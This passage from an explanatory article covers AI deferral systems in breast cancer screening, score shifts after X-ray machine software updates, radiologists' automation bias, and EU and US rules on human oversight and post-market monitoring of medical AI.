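CoDoC also helped at an American screening center where the diagnostic AI, which had not trained on the center's patients, was less accurate than before. After tuning on local cases, the combined system did better than either the AI or the radiologists alone, and the radiologists read fewer than half of the exams. But engineers knew about this shift and had true diagnoses for the local cases. If the AI's scores change later without anyone noticing, CoDoC will keep applying the rule it learned from the old ones.

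Deferral cannot always help. The group tested five commercial AI systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, and CoDoC improved all but the two strongest. To check whether a better rule could improve those two, the researchers let the deferral system learn from the test answers, which gives an upper limit on what any rule based on the AI's score could achieve. Even then, deferral brought almost no improvement. In places that require a radiologist's opinion anyway, this kind of analysis could at least identify the cases where the radiologist is least likely to catch an AI error.

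These results come from past exams that radiologists read in the ordinary way. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the tests as covering "hypothetical medical settings". A radiologist who receives only the difficult exams might read them differently, perhaps recalling more women because cancer is more common in that group.

Later studies have supported the general idea. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes work by Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands. Their AI estimated the probability of cancer in each exam and, separately, how uncertain that estimate was. The AI decided an exam alone only when its estimate was certain, and two radiologists read the rest.

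The group tuned the system on half of 41,469 old exams and tested it on the other half. The AI decided 38% of the exams alone, with almost no change in recalls (23.6 per 1,000 women instead of 23.9) or in cancers found (6.6 instead of 6.7). Its AUC was 0.96 on the exams where it was certain and 0.87 on the others, so the uncertainty estimate was informative. The AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts.

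Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the hybrid system missed one while certain of its reading, in a 52-year-old woman. The first radiologist had rated the breast normal, the second had found it suspicious, and she was recalled after arbitration. One miss is a good result, but the test set contained fewer than 200 cancers. It also came from the same Dutch program as the tuning data, so the study did not test whether the AI's certainty stays reliable under distribution shift.

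Deferral has also worked in other kinds of imaging. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging* reports that a similar system for judging the severity of liver scarring reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. Its accuracy score was 0.92 on patients from the original source and 0.86 to 0.87 on patients from other sources.

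How a system measures its uncertainty also matters. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (2022), Liu, Gallego and Barbieri added an uncertainty estimate to a system for detecting fluid around the lungs. The share of patients it passed to a doctor fell from 69% to 36%, and the F1 score stayed the same.

### When the X-ray machine changes

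All these systems compare a score with a fixed threshold, and a new X-ray machine can change the scores. Researchers in Aberdeen found this when they ran Mia, a commercial AI for breast screening, on 55,916 exams from a Scottish program. Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women at the threshold its maker had preset, whereas the program had recalled 5.0%. Mia still ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, so the main problem was the threshold. Mia's maker had not evaluated it on images from the program's model of X-ray machine, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions.

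The team gave the maker a sample of local exams, and the maker chose a higher threshold. The researchers then plotted Mia's monthly recall rate for each machine and found a sudden jump on four of the five, at different dates. Information stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an update to the machine's own software. Mia had not changed, but its monthly recall rate rose from between 8% and 13% before the updates to between 24% and 39% afterward.

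The updates were a subtle shift for the radiologists. The first reader's recall rate stayed in roughly the same range, and the share of cancers they found did not fall. With separate thresholds for the old and new machine software, Mia recalled 13.0% of women in the test data and detected 277 of 303 cancers, compared with 261 for the first reader. The exams were several years old, so no patient was affected.

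Google's researchers found a similar effect with a different AI, which they tested on exams from 115,973 British women (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). The AI recalled 6.3% of women whose images came from an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those whose images came from the Selenia Dimensions, the machine used in Scotland.

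They then ran the AI at 12 London screening sites without showing its results to the radiologists. They had chosen the thresholds using exams from around 2016, and the live run began in late 2023. Since nobody could yet know which women had a cancer that screening had missed, the team watched the recall rate and compared it with the first radiologist's. After about two weeks, they raised the thresholds:

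| | AI's recall rate | First radiologist's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, before the change | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, after | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, before the change | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, after | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The new threshold was meant to keep the AI within two percentage points of the radiologist, and it did so at the first service but not at the second. Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to causes including the newer machines, radiologists who had become more selective, and differences among the women screened. The AI's ability to rank exams did not decline.

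In both studies, a change in the recall rate signalled a possible problem without the need for confirmed diagnoses. Such a change cannot normally show whether the model is faulty or the patients have changed, but the radiologists provided a comparison. Their recall rate in Scotland held steady while Mia's tripled, so a sudden rise in cancer was an unlikely explanation. This comparison works only if the radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results, because if they follow those results, their recall rate rises too.

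The recall rate is also much easier to monitor than accuracy. A service that screens 1,000 women a month finds about eight cancers. If its AI began to miss 30% of cancers instead of 10%, the AI would flag five or six of the eight instead of about seven, a difference that often occurs by chance. But a rise in monthly recalls from 100 to 300 women would be noticeable within days.

Both of these shifts raised the scores, which is the safer direction. If an update tripled the share of high-risk exams in a program like Sweden's, about a third of exams would have a second reader, the workload saving would shrink from 44% to about 33%, and staff would soon complain. If an update lowered the scores instead, the workload would fall further, which a manager might welcome. But some exams with cancer would lose their second reader, and the cancers missed as a result would appear over the next two years.

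The University of Aberdeen quotes Professor Anderson, one of the researchers, as saying that such updates make continuous quality monitoring essential. The problem did not end the software's use in the region. O'Shea (2026) reports in *AI mammography tool boosts detection, cuts workload* that the same Scottish health service tested a later version of Mia, partly in live use, and that this version could find 10% more cancers and reduce workload by more than 30%.

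### Radiologists who follow the AI

A human reader is a good safeguard only if the reader can disagree with the AI. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

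| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The experiment probably overstates the danger in a real clinic, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than a good AI's would be and nobody's health depended on the ratings. Every image came with a suggestion, so the gap may be partly due to the 12 images being harder to rate.

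Another experiment suggests that very experienced readers can completely resist some of the AI's errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with and without AI. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

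For a screening program, the more worrying error is a cancer that the AI misses. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British screening readers each read 60 exams with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Sánchez treats the result as a preliminary signal because the study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

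This also affects the deferral rule, where h is usually the average human error rate. The relevant rate is how often people are wrong when the model is wrong. A reader who has already seen the model's answer may be much worse than average on those cases. The reader and the model then fail together, as a car's driving software and its monitor do when both rely on the same faulty camera.

Radiologists in the Swedish trial could see the AI's output and were presumably subject to the same bias, yet they found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without AI. On the exams in that trial, the AI's help evidently outweighed the harm from the bias. That could change if a distribution shift made the AI miss more cancers, because the radiologists might then miss them too.

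Telling people about the problem does not seem to be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. In a small mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* found no significant difference in errors between groups given different messages about how to regard the AI.

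A more promising approach is to have radiologists record their opinion before they see the AI's result. In ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective study of mammography, radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading. An exam with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the radiologists' opinions independent, but they lose the help that probably let radiologists find the extra cancers in MASAI.

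Long use of AI might also weaken the skills that oversight depends on. Sánchez cites a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. In exams done without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before AI was introduced, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. This is weak evidence of lost skill, because patients or working conditions may also have changed. Breast screening programs could check for the same effect by having radiologists read some exams without AI.

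### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses both problems, but the relevant duties do not apply yet. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, overrule its output, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Given the experiments above, awareness of this bias alone will probably not protect patients much.

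Article 14 ties the amount of human oversight to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It requires confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. It does not outright forbid a screening program from letting AI clear some mammograms alone, but the program would have to justify that choice. National screening rules can be stricter. Kelly and colleagues note that the British program requires two human readers.

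Article 72 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to follow a written plan for collecting and analyzing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. In the Scottish case, the AI's supplier would have needed to learn about another company's update to the hospital's machines. The Act allows suppliers to use data from hospitals, so this could work if hospitals promptly report machine updates and recall rates.

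The AI Act's original deadlines for high-risk systems were August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Mammography software generally belongs to the second group because it is a medical device. The EU's medical device law already requires its suppliers to monitor their products. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing that law so that the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. The duties may therefore change again before 2028.

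In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has mostly relied on advising companies to monitor their medical AI. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the agency can require further monitoring of particular devices, but no general rule requires every supplier to keep measuring the accuracy of its AI. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that companies plan how they will monitor performance and respond to changes in the data. In September 2025, it asked the public how to detect and measure such changes.

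Injury reports would be a poor way to discover a shift in breast screening, because a doctor who diagnoses an interval cancer cannot easily know that a software update lowered the AI's score a year earlier. American rules provide another safeguard by requiring a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram.

The FDA also lets a company describe certain future changes in its original application and make them later without filing another. A supplier could use this provision to reset a threshold after a machine update, as the Scottish and London teams needed to do. The supplier would have to specify in advance how it would choose and test the new threshold, and a hospital would still have to notice that the old one had stopped working.
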